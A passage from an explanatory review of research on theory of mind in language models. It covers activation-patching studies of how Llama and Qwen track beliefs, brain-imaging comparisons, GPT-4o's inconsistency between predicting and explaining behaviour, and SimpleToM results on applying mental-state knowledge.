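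The decisive experiment tested whether the last token carries such a label or the word "coffee". The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and Bob then fills his bottle with another new drink. The question is the same, but the right answer is now "tea". They copied the vector at the last token, a colon, from the run on this second story into the run on the first. If the vector carried the answer, the model should output "tea". If it carried the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the *original* story and output "beer". "Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories, and the model would not have given it in either run without the copied vector.

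The model's answer was "beer" when the researchers patched any layer from 34 to 52, and "tea" when they patched layers above 56. The switch to "tea" occurred in all 80 pairs of stories they tested. Evidently the vector carries a label until about layer 52, and the model replaces the label with a word over the next few layers. The lookback account had predicted the answer "beer", which an association between Carla, cups and coffee could not explain.

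The researchers tested the other steps in similar ways and arrived at this sequence:

| What the model has represented | At which tokens | Layers of Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Order labels for characters and containers | Their names in the story | 20–34 |
| The labels bound together | The two drinks | 33–38 |
| Order label of the right drink | Last token of the prompt | 34–52 |
| The drink itself | Last token of the prompt | 56 and above |

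In one test of the cloakroom idea, Prakash and colleagues swapped the labels at the names of the characters and containers but kept the copies stored at the drinks fixed. The two halves of each ticket no longer matched, and the model named the other drink. When they made the same swap but let the model recompute the copies, both halves changed together and the answer mostly stayed the same. They also found the whole sequence in Qwen2.5-14B and in Llama-3.1-405B, which is almost six times as large as the first model they studied.

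This may not show that the model tracks beliefs, because nobody in the restaurant is ever mistaken. Each character either knows what is in a container or has no idea, so "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" The procedure does depend on whose belief the question is about. When the researchers asked about a character and a container that did not belong together, the model answered "unknown", and when they swapped the characters' labels, it named a drink instead. But the experiment tests only whether the model can track who knows what, and psychologists invented the false-belief task because such tests leave simpler explanations open.

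Prakash and colleagues also ran some of their experiments on BigToM, an existing set of stories that includes characters with false beliefs. In one story, the right answer was "almond milk". When they patched in the last token's vector from an unrelated story whose answer was the first option mentioned, Llama-3-70B changed its answer to "oat milk", the first option in the story it was reading. This worked at layers 33 to 51, nearly the same range as before. The researchers call the evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories do not come in pairs that differ in a single detail. They also found that the model encoded the labels along different directions in the two sets of stories. The model seems to use one procedure with more than one encoding, which slightly weakens the case for a single, general belief tracker.

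### When Bob can see Carla

In another version, the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee, although he never touched it. To answer correctly, the model has to include Carla's actions in what Bob knows, but not Bob's actions in what Carla knows.

Prakash and colleagues think the model does this with a third lookback. The model creates a label at the sentence about who can see whom, and a copy of the label travels to the question. Attention heads match the two copies and bring back information about the character who was seen. To test this, the researchers patched activations from stories in which one character could see the other's actions into stories in which he could not, where the right answer was "unknown". Patching the sentence about seeing changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching the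 question changed it only after layer 31. At the layers in between, neither patch changed the answer on its own, but patching both places together did. That is what one would expect if the model needs matching copies of the label at those layers.

It is less clear what the lookback retrieves. The researchers' best guess is the order label of the character who was seen, but they say they cannot settle the question using stories with only two characters.

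The visibility lookback is the step in the study that comes closest to reasoning about a mind, because it connects what people see with what they believe. But the story states who can observe whom, and the instructions state that observing an action produces a belief. The altered stories with transparent containers, which GPT-4 failed, gave neither piece of information. The visibility lookback explains how a model can use a stated fact about perception, but not how it would infer one.

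### More characters, and beliefs about beliefs

Ordering labels work well with two characters, two containers and two drinks. With three of each, all three models still succeeded when no character could see another, but none reliably answered the questions about who could see whom.

Language models have trouble with longer lists even when no beliefs are involved. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how nine models, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, handle prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" In lists of twenty such groups, the models relied on position mainly for groups near the beginning or the end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the patched models' answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The models also used the word in the question to find its partner, or followed a pointer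 that led directly to the answer. A model that combined all three methods had 95% agreement with the language models' output probabilities. The sequence that Prakash and colleagues traced may therefore be specific to short stories, and models may use other methods in a novel or a long conversation.

Prakash and colleagues also analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly, so their account explains its successes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines failures, using questions like "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four people watched the cake's last move together, the answer is simply where the cake is, so the question is easier than it looks. The study therefore counts how many separate events in the story each question depends on. In the Hi-ToM benchmark, only 2.5% of the questions with four nested beliefs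 depended on four different events.

They wrote new stories in which every layer of belief rested on its own event, and tested recent models in September 2026 without extended reasoning. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92% on questions about one person's belief to 32.5% on questions with four nested beliefs. Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 69.5% to 16%. These failures are weak evidence about whether the models have a theory of mind, because twenty human volunteers, who could not reread the stories, answered only 6.7% of the four-layer questions correctly, and extended reasoning raised the models' average on these questions to about 60%. Letting Claude Opus 5.5 choose among seven options also raised its accuracy across all the questions on the prose stories from 34% to 92%.

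You and colleagues examined two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, because the developers of GPT-6 Sol and Claude have not released the parameters needed to look inside them. They blocked the model's access to one paragraph of the story at a time while it answered. When the model's answer was right, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event made that answer more than 100,000 times less probable on average, and hiding other paragraphs had little effect. On the four-layer questions, 75% of Gemma's errors and half of Qwen's were right answers to a shorter question, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. In most of these cases, the model had retrieved the wrong belief from the story. It had used the paragraph that settles the shorter question, and hiding the paragraph it should have used made almost no difference.

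This kind of error fits the idea that models answer belief questions by looking things up. It also raises the possibility that the lookup is not specific to minds, since a model could search a story for the contents of a cup, the subject of a photograph or the value of a variable in the same way.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues tested this possibility with three tasks that share a structure. In one belief story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Once she is out of sight, the owner moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the model must say where Alice would look for it. In the photograph version, someone takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the model must say where the picture shows the truck. The third task is a few lines of Python code in which `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so `b` keeps its old contents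 when `a` changes.

Each task also has a version in which nothing goes out of date. Alice watches the truck move, the photographer arrives after the move, or the code uses `b = a`. That line makes `b` another name for the same list, so `b` changes whenever `a` does.

The researchers patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B, one at a time, and repeated part of the analysis on the 1,472 heads of Gemma-2-27B. For each head, they measured how far the patch shifted the model's preference from one candidate answer to the other. Some pairs of prompts differed only in whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date, and the researchers arranged the two locations in these pairs so that the right answer stayed the same. Other pairs differed only in the right answer.

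Two groups of attention heads mattered in Qwen. Heads in layers 29 to 35, which Sahin and colleagues call divergence heads, mattered most when the prompts differed in whether something was out of date. Heads in layers 36 to 46, which retrieve the answer, mattered most when the prompts differed in the answer. The groups shared only five heads in the belief task and one in each of the other tasks. When the prompts differed in both respects, the effect of patching each head was close to the sum of its effects when they differed in each respect alone, with a correlation of 0.98. Gemma had the same two groups, again with the retrieval heads in later layers.

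The three tasks relied on much the same divergence heads. Sahin and colleagues compared the pattern of effects across all of Qwen's heads and found correlations of 0.90 between belief and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between belief and photographs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same heads mattered in the same proportions. The belief stories correlated more strongly with Python code than with the photograph stories, even though the two sets of stories are much more alike in wording.

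The same heads can matter in two tasks and still carry different information in each, so the researchers also tried to transfer the signal from one task to another. They selected 22 divergence heads and calculated the average difference between their outputs for out-of-date and current photographs. Then they added this difference to the same heads while Qwen was answering belief questions. They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens. A shift of one logit multiplies the odds between two answers by about 2.7. On 72 belief prompts, the signal from photographs shifted the model towards the other location by 23.2 logits more than a random change of the same size did. The signal from the belief stories shifted it by 20.9 logits, and the signal from code by 15.6. When the researchers reversed the signal, the model shifted in the opposite direction.

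Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The belief signal had 68% as much effect on photograph prompts as the photographs' own signal, and 36% as much effect on code prompts as the code's own signal. The model uses much of the same machinery for these tasks, but it does not appear to handle them identically.

These findings count against the idea that Qwen merely recalls the Sally story, because there would be no reason for a memorised plot about people leaving rooms to involve the same heads as a copied Python list. A much more abstract pattern could still explain the results, such as "something changed, so give the earlier value". In the stories, the outdated answer was also always the location mentioned first, so the heads might have been tracking position. Sahin and colleagues checked this with the code task, where they could move the answer around in the prompt. The outputs of the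 divergence heads depended far more on whether the list was a copy than on where the relevant item stood, and the heads still affected the answer when the researchers kept its position fixed.

How the two groups of heads work together is less certain. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence heads indicate whether to use the old value or the current one, and that the later heads then retrieve it with the kind of lookback Prakash and colleagues found. In one experiment, they subtracted the false-belief signal just before the main retrieval heads, which then attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one. But Qwen still answered 94.2% of the false-belief prompts correctly, down from 96.9%. Adding the signal to true-belief prompts had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%. The model's answer must also depend on information carried by other routes.

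### A brain region for beliefs

Human brains may handle beliefs and photographs less alike. In *People thinking about thinking people*, Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) scanned volunteers' brains as they read short stories. In one, John tells Emily that his car is a Porsche when it is a Ford, and she believes him. In another, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple to the ground before the film is developed. In seven people, the researchers had already used separate stories to locate a region at the temporo-parietal junction, towards the back of the brain on each side. The region's signal rose by 1.6% during false-belief stories and by 0.7% during false-photograph stories.

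People took slightly longer to answer the photograph questions, so difficulty alone does not explain the region's response. Descriptions of someone's appearance produced no stronger a signal than descriptions of objects, but stories about what someone wanted did, so the mere presence of a person does not explain the response either.

Dufour, Redcay and colleagues (2013), in *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample*, later used the contrast between beliefs and photographs to study 462 neurotypical adults and 31 adults with autism. They found no difference in brain activity between the groups, although these autistic participants had difficulty with theory of mind in earlier tests of moral judgment. So typical activity in the region evidently does not guarantee typical skill at understanding people.

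Researchers also disagree about how specialised the region is. Mitchell, in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, challenged the claim that its right side is used only for thinking about beliefs. Studies had linked roughly the same area to shifting attention when something unexpected happens. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, scanned people at higher resolution and concluded that thinking about beliefs and shifting attention involve separate, neighbouring regions.

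The comparison with Qwen is loose. A brain scan averages over huge numbers of neurons and records a correlation, whereas Sahin and colleagues changed individual heads and measured the effect on the answer. The brain region and the heads may also do different jobs. Sahin and colleagues cite a later scanning study in which activity in the right-hand region reflected what another person believed, whether or not it was true. Qwen's divergence heads do roughly the opposite, since they register whether a representation is out of date while other heads handle its content.

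Photographs are an imperfect comparison for beliefs. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* gives the example of Julia, who thinks an ice-cream van is at the lake when it has gone to the town hall. Her belief is false because it is about where the van is *now*, whereas an old photograph of the van at the lake still correctly shows where the van was at the time. A signpost that someone has turned the wrong way would be a closer match for a false belief, and it would be worth testing on the same heads.

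### Can general machinery count as understanding?

Research on children suggests that a model could treat beliefs much as it treats photographs and still understand them. Young children find photograph tasks about as hard as belief tasks, and *The neuroscience of theory of mind* (Saxe, 2006) raises the possibility that they develop a general grasp of how representations relate to the world. The best evidence that Saxe saw for an ability specific to minds was that autistic children often fail the belief tasks but pass the ones about photographs or drawings. We would still say that a four-year-old understands Sally's mistake if the same ability helped her with photographs, so a model should not be judged differently for building its answers from general-purpose parts.

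The more serious worry is that these parts do too little to count as a causal model of the mind, which has to cover desires as well as beliefs. Unlike a photograph, Alice has desires and acts on them, so a model should take into account that she wants tacos when it predicts where she will go. But she wants them in every version of the story, so the model can ignore her desire and report where she thinks the truck is, just as it would report the location shown in a photograph. If Alice had fallen out with the owner and wanted to avoid the truck, predicting where she would go would require different reasoning from reporting what a photograph shows. Neither Prakash and colleagues nor Sahin and colleagues examined what happens inside a model when a character's desires change.

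The model might also have components specific to minds in a part of the process that nobody has mapped. Sahin and colleagues used three story templates, in which the characters stay informed in different ways. Alice watches the truck move, Jennifer hears about her friend's new hair colour by phone, and Sarah agrees to let a librarian reshelve her book. The model has to convert each of these events into the same signal that the belief is up to date. For a photograph, it needs only the order of events. The researchers patched the heads at the last token of the prompt, after the model has done most of this conversion. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out circuits that deal only with beliefs.

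Intentions pose a further problem that neither study set out to address. In all of these stories, the answer already appears in the prompt, such as "coffee" or "Elm Avenue", and a lookback only has to find and copy it. Priya's reason for fetching a glass of water does not appear in her story, so a lookback alone could not supply it.

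## Do a model's predictions and explanations of behaviour come from one model of the mind?

To explain why Priya fetched the water, a system has to work backwards from what she did. If it has a causal model of the mind, it will use the same principles to explain actions as to predict them, so its explanations and predictions should be consistent.

Forward prediction starts from someone's beliefs, desires and costs, such as the effort or time an action takes. The usual assumption is that people choose whatever they expect to get them the most of what they want for the least trouble. Inverse inference starts from the action and asks which beliefs and desires would have led to it. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, describe a line of research that treats this as a calculation in probability:

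P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability that someone has a certain mental state, given what they did. On the right, P(action | mental state) is a forward prediction, the probability that a person in that mental state would act this way. P(mental state) is how likely the mental state was before anyone saw the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get actual probabilities, an observer multiplies the two terms on the right for each mental state under consideration, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

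Priya might have fetched the water because she was thirsty. That explanation is quite likely before anyone sees what she does with the water, but thirsty people seldom leave a full glass beside someone else's lectern, so the product of the two probabilities is small. A system that explains behaviour this way cannot keep its explanations separate from its predictions, because the formula includes the forward prediction.

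### Fruit in a box and films at a festival

Muchovej and colleagues built two small tasks to check whether GPT-4o's predictions and explanations are consistent with each other. In the fruit task, a man stands in the corner of a room beside a closed box, and a covered basket is in the opposite corner, about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The man cannot see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, which may be wrong. He likes apples, oranges or both, and GPT-4o has to predict which container he will go to.

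In the film task, a man at a foreign film festival can choose between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Every film lasts two hours, so he can't see both. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture, and he doesn't speak the language well enough to find out which. He has beliefs about the two films, and he likes one or both genres. The early film corresponds to the nearby box and the later film to the distant basket, so the two tasks have the same logic.

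Each task is small enough to test completely. There are nine ways to fill the two containers, nine possible sets of beliefs about their contents, and three sets of likes (the researchers left out a man who dislikes both fruits), which makes 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 combinations.

In one of these combinations, John believes that the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, but the reverse is true. He likes apples and dislikes oranges. Suppose, with invented values, that an apple is worth 10 to him, an orange is worth 0, and walking across the room to the basket subtracts 3. Given his beliefs, going to the box is worth 0 and going to the basket is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so he will go to the basket. A system that ignored his beliefs would predict that he goes to the box, where the apples really are.

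In the inverse version, the system has to infer what John likes from his beliefs and his walk to the basket. The example assumes that all three sets of likes were equally probable at the start. The other probabilities in this table are also invented.

| What John likes | Probability before he acts | Probability that he would walk to the basket | Product | Probability after he acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
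| Apples only | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 88% |
| Both fruits | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 10% |
| Oranges only | 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 2% |

If John liked both fruits, he would probably have taken an orange from the box beside him, so his walk to the basket suggests that he likes only apples. Suppose a system has a strange theory that people seek out food they dislike. It would predict that an apple-lover with John's beliefs takes an orange from the box, and if it saw John walk to the basket, it should infer that he dislikes apples. Both answers would seem wrong to a person, but Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, would count them as a success because they come from one theory. By this standard, a system fails only if its explanations clash with its own predictions.

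### Coherent, abstract and consistent

Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o for coherence, abstractness and consistency, which they consider the defining features of a theory. A coherent system combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically. An abstract one applies the same principles when the setting changes, and a consistent one explains actions with the same model of the mind it uses to predict them. GPT-4o answered in a fixed format without reasoning first, and the researchers measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to possible next tokens, such as "box" and "basket".

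One test of coherence compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a simple program that always made the rational choice. The two agreed on 87% of the fruit combinations, only slightly more than the 85% that a system would get by always answering "box". "Box" is usually the rational answer because crossing the room to the basket makes sense only if the man thinks the basket holds something he likes and the box doesn't.

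But GPT-4o did not answer "box" every time. Judging by the percentages in an earlier draft by Muchovej and colleagues, it sent the man across the room in 34 of the 36 cases where he had good reason to go, and in 29 cases where he had no good reason to. This is decent evidence that it was taking his beliefs and desires into account. In the film task, its agreement with the program fell to 60%. Judging by the figures, it chose the later film in all 36 cases where waiting made sense, and in 97 cases where waiting did not.

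To test abstractness, the researchers measured how well GPT-4o's answers in one task predicted its answers in the other, rather than comparing them with a rational person's. If GPT-4o used a fully abstract model of the mind, the correlation should be close to 1. For predictions of actions, it was 0.48. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the action and asked it to infer the missing beliefs, the missing desires, or both. The correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 when GPT-4o inferred both together.

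Even if GPT-4o had a separate theory for each setting, its predictions and explanations could still agree within a single task. To test this, Muchovej and colleagues put GPT-4o's own action predictions into the formula to calculate which mental states it should infer from each action. They then compared these with the mental states GPT-4o gave when asked directly. The two did not correlate positively in the fruit task. In the film task, the correlation was 0.57 for desires, but only 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for desires and beliefs together.

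GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs were the most stable across the two tasks, yet in the film task they were almost unrelated to its predictions. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that the prompts stated what the containers really held and which films were showing. If GPT-4o assumed that the man believed the truth, its inferences about his beliefs would match across tasks whatever he did.

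People may not follow the formula exactly either, so Muchovej and colleagues added a more lenient test. They gave GPT-4o each mental state it had inferred to explain an action and checked whether it then predicted that action.

| What GPT-4o had to infer | Correlation between the two tasks | Inferred state leads back to the action: fruit | Inferred state leads back to the action: films |
|---|---|---|---|
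| Beliefs | 0.78 | 78% | 81% |
| Desires | 0.18 | 58% | 83% |
| Both together | 0.39 | 56% | 89% |

Guessing mental states at random would give an average score of about 50%. GPT-4o barely beat this in the fruit task when it had to infer desires, either alone or together with beliefs, but it did much better in the film task. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its action predictions are "unrelated to its mental-state inferences". That seems right for desires in the fruit task, but too strong for the film task.

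### Is the standard fair?

Some of GPT-4o's low scores come from the tests themselves. If John thinks that both containers hold both fruits, nothing he might like would give him a reason to cross the room, but the prompts still ask what he likes when he crosses it. Under the rational rule, no desire explains 5 of the 18 combinations of beliefs and action. A perfectly rational predictor could therefore reach only about 72% on the lenient test for desires in the fruit task, where GPT-4o scored 58%. This limit does not apply when GPT-4o can choose both the belief and the desire, and it did no better there, scoring 56%. But that version has only 18 prompts per task, so the score is based on 10 correct answers out of 18.

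The two tasks may also be less alike than their logic suggests. Someone at a festival might happily spend an hour-and-a-half wait over dinner, and might worry about missing the start of a film that begins in five minutes. GPT-4o chose the later film about twice as often as it chose the basket. If all its answers had been all-or-nothing, this difference alone would have limited the correlation between the tasks to about 0.54, and the actual correlation was 0.48. Much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation could therefore arise because GPT-4o treats waiting as less of a burden than walking, which is compatible with a single theory of how burdens affect people.

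The questions were also worded differently. In the prompts that Muchovej and colleagues printed in the 2025 paper, the question in the fruit task is which container John *would* take fruit from, while the question in the film task is which screening Alex *should* go to. A model may treat a question about what someone should do as a request for advice, and answer it using facts the person doesn't know.

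The researchers' method of reading the model's answers also overestimates the probability of words that span more than one token. One such word is "dislikes", which GPT-4o's tokenizer splits into "dis" and "likes". This affects answers about desires, which had the lowest correlation. The researchers doubt that it matters much because the same distortion occurs in both tasks.

A test that reads next-token probabilities also excludes models whose developers don't release them, which is why Muchovej and colleagues could not test Claude 3.5. A tester could instead ask a model to state its probabilities in words. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) checked whether a single underlying belief could account for a model's answers to several questions about the same thing. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of such beliefs, especially in highly capable models. The study examined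 models' own beliefs, but the same method would work for the beliefs they attribute to others.

It would also let models reason before they answer, which might help them compare the options or work backwards from an action. Earlier results on whether reasoning helps are mixed. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, reasoning models had a clear advantage on the ToMBench benchmark but did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts in every comparison on ToMATO.

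Nobody has shown that people would pass these tests. The study's rational program is a set of rules, and the researchers did not give the prompts to people. Studies of inverse planning have found that the formula predicts people's judgments well in small artificial worlds. But those results do not show that a person's explanations would fit their own predictions across 243 combinations, or that they would carry over from fruit to films.

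People may not run the full calculation either. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) notes that the calculation becomes demanding when there are many possible actions, and that other researchers have proposed strategies that need less computation. It suggests that people consider only a few alternatives that suit the situation. When Alice and Bob share one burrito, an observer's inference depends on what else the observer thinks they could have ordered. Two tasks could bring different alternatives to mind, so even a person with a single theory of the mind might answer them differently.

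All the results come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, tested in November 2024. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to perform similarly, because language models struggle to recover causal models from statistical regularities. They accept that future models might develop a theory of mind, or might keep getting better at social tasks without one. No one appears to have published results for a newer model on the three tests, so it is unknown whether the best models of late 2026 would pass.

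### The restaurant that was closed

A separate experiment makes it harder to blame everything on the test's design. Gelpí and colleagues described someone choosing where to have lunch. The person starts in a room from which only a Chinese restaurant is visible, and walks through two more rooms until a Japanese restaurant comes into view, but it is closed. The person turns back and eats at the Chinese restaurant, although a Mexican one is also open. The natural explanation is that this person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

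The researchers gave GPT-4o a list of 20 possible preferences and asked how probable each was. On average, it gave the right one a probability of 1.2%, less than the 5% it would have given if it had treated all 20 as equally likely. Asking it to reason through the steps of the calculation in a single reply raised this to 11.9%. The researchers then had GPT-4o estimate how likely each move in the walk would be under each preference, and combined the estimates using the formula. This gave the right preference a probability of 48.4%. When they changed the story so that the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still walked away from it, the probability of that preference correctly dropped to 0.3%.

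GPT-4o's forward predictions therefore contained much of the information needed to explain the walk, but it made little use of them when the researchers asked for the explanation directly. Muchovej and colleagues describe this kind of failure. The result also suggests that GPT-4o's weak point was working backwards from actions to preferences, since its predictions of actions from preferences were good enough for the formula to work.

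Developers can train models to do better at this. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to infer mental states in one step, using a planning program's estimates of how likely each action is. A model trained this way might pass a consistency test in familiar settings, so a tester would also need to try it in one that looks quite different.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

The same disconnection appears in ordinary stories, where it is easier to see. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote about a can of Pringles that has mouldy crisps in it. Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The test has three questions:

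- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? This is a mental-state question, and the answer is no.
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? This is an applied question, because the answer depends on what she knows. She will pay.
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? This is also an applied question, and the answer is yes, since she had no way of knowing.

The full set has 1,147 stories about things that people can't easily find out, such as hidden faults in second-hand goods or what happens behind the scenes in a restaurant. GPT and Claude models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators judged valid in every respect. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to infer, for example, that nobody can see into a Pringles can.

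Most of the stronger models answered the mental-state question almost perfectly but did badly on the other two. Guessing would score 50% on each.

| Model | Is the character aware? | What will the character do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
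| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 predicted behaviour less accurately than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released almost a year earlier. In a small comparison using 50 of the stories, people's accuracy varied much less across the three questions than the models' did. *DialToM* (2026) notes that some models tested on another benchmark, RecToM, could also identify mental states but failed to use them to predict behaviour.

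If a single causal model produced all three answers, Mary's ignorance of the mould should also affect the prediction. A learned verbal pattern would explain the errors more easily, because "mouldy" and "report" are associated. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When the researchers prompted it to think step by step, it gave the same answer and explained that the neighbour would be worried about safety. That would be a sensible reaction to a snake, but the explanation did not consider whether the neighbour knew there was one.

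The near-perfect scores on the mental-state question are somewhat suspect because every character in the set is unaware of the hidden fact, so a model that always answered "no" would get 100%. Kosinski's first tasks had the same weakness, and controls like those he added later would help here. For example, if a shop assistant had told Mary about the mould, a model that tracks her beliefs should change all three of its answers.

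The question of whether an act was reasonable is also less clear than the other two. Someone could take it to ask whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea, and answer no. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings with three strong models, and none scored above 30%, so the original wording is probably not the whole explanation.

### A reminder of what Mary knows

If a model correctly answers that Mary is unaware but does not use this to predict her behaviour, including the answer in the prompt might help. Gu and colleagues put the mental-state question and the model's own answer into the prompt before asking what Mary would do. GPT-4o's accuracy on behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had little effect. Telling the models to think carefully about what each person was or was not aware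 of worked much better, raising GPT-4o's accuracy to 87.4% on behaviour and 86.7% on reasonableness.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, compared reminders with other kinds of help in three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B. One was an answered example, in which the prompt included another story of the same type with its behaviour question and the correct answer. Another was brief training, in which they used that example to make a few small adjustments to the model's parameters, then undid them before the next question. The results for Llama-3.1-8B depended heavily on the type of help.

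| Help given to Llama-3.1-8B | Is the character aware? | What will the character do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Instruction to think step by step | 100.0% | 32.7% | 38.3% |
| Reminder of the mental state | 99.2% | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| One answered example | 99.4% | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Brief training on the example | 99.2% | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Reminder and brief training | 99.8% | 69.7% | 33.7% |

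The reminder more than doubled Llama's score on behaviour without changing the model. Saxena and colleagues give two possible explanations for the original gap. Llama might lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to an action, or it might have that reasoning and fail to use it. The reminder contained only an answer that Llama had just given, so its success favours the second explanation.

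The gain from the reminder does not prove this, because the reminder also reveals that awareness matters here, and knowing which facts matter is a large part of understanding people. A model could also achieve the same gain by matching words, since an answer in which Mary reports the mould fits the text less well once the prompt states that she is unaware of it. Researchers could test this by giving Llama a false reminder that Mary *is* aware and checking whether it then predicts that she will report the mould. The test would also need stories in which characters really are aware, so that a model could not succeed by always predicting that they carry on as normal.

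The answered example is even weaker evidence of hidden ability. In every story, the right answer to the behaviour question is what an unaware person would do, and a single example may reveal this. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out a general shift towards one kind of answer, and that the examples may have supplied useful information. They also warn that when one form of help fails, this does not prove that the model lacks the ability, because another form may succeed.

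The answered example also lowered Llama's score on reasonableness from 26.2% to 14.0%, while more than doubling its score on behaviour. The example always showed a behaviour question, even when the model's next task was to judge whether an act was reasonable. Llama could learn from it that people in Mary's position will pay, but not whether to blame them. To judge Mary fairly, a model also has to apply the principle that what people knew at the time affects whether they acted reasonably. Without that principle, it can correctly predict that Mary will pay and still call the purchase unreasonable because the crisps are mouldy.

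This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, and the other two models' scores on reasonableness moved in opposite directions. With an answered example, Qwen's score fell from 74.0% to 45.4%, while GPT-oss's rose from 3.1% to 26.8%. GPT-oss scored 42.2% with an example from a different type of story. All of GPT-oss's scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had a strong tendency to answer "not reasonable", and the examples may simply have weakened that tendency.

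The way researchers collect answers also affects the scores. Without help, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.6% on reasonableness in Gu and colleagues' study and 26.2% in Saxena and colleagues'. Gu and colleagues had the model write its answer, while Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to each option. The reminder lowered Llama's score to 27.2% in the first study but raised it to 34.0% in the second. With differences this large, a change of about ten points in the reasonableness score is weak evidence of how a model understands people.

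Reminders may also help less when a question depends on several mental states. Saxena and colleagues used DynToM, a benchmark in which each story has five linked scenes. In one story, a business analyst at a hotel grows suspicious of some guests, learns that they were on a scavenger hunt, and later finds that an employee has been falsifying the stock records. The hardest questions ask how a character's beliefs or feelings change from scene to scene, with seven or eight possible answers. The researchers gave three models a table of the correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions for every scene. Llama's overall score rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, and Qwen, the best of the three, reached 42.2%. Even with the correct mental states, these models could not reliably work out how one state led to the next.

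## Can a model tell what a person wants when that person acts under threat?

Mary's purchase of the mouldy crisps is misleading about what she wants because she doesn't know they are mouldy. A threat can make an action just as misleading even when the person knows all the relevant facts. A man who hands his wallet to a robber, like the cashier who empties the till at gunpoint, acts intentionally but not voluntarily. He wants to stay alive. An observer who overlooked the threat would mistake him for someone who likes giving money to strangers.

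Coercion is a good test for language models because the same action means something different when a person is under threat. If the tester chooses the stories well, a model that has learned to associate giving money with kindness will make mistakes, and so will one that has learned to associate guns with fear.

### A wallet, a gun and a pair of headphones

Suppose that Daniel gives all his cash to a stranger in the street, and we want to know whether he is generous. All the numbers here are invented. Before he acts, we think there is a 10% chance that he is generous. A generous person would give freely in this situation with a probability of 0.8, and anyone else with a probability of 0.02. The inference formula from the fruit and film tasks then gives:

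P(generous | free gift) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) = 0.080 / 0.098 ≈ 82%

If the stranger points a gun at Daniel, almost anyone would pay. Say that the probability is 0.99 for a generous person and 0.95 for anyone else:

P(generous | gift at gunpoint) = (0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.099 / 0.954 ≈ 10%

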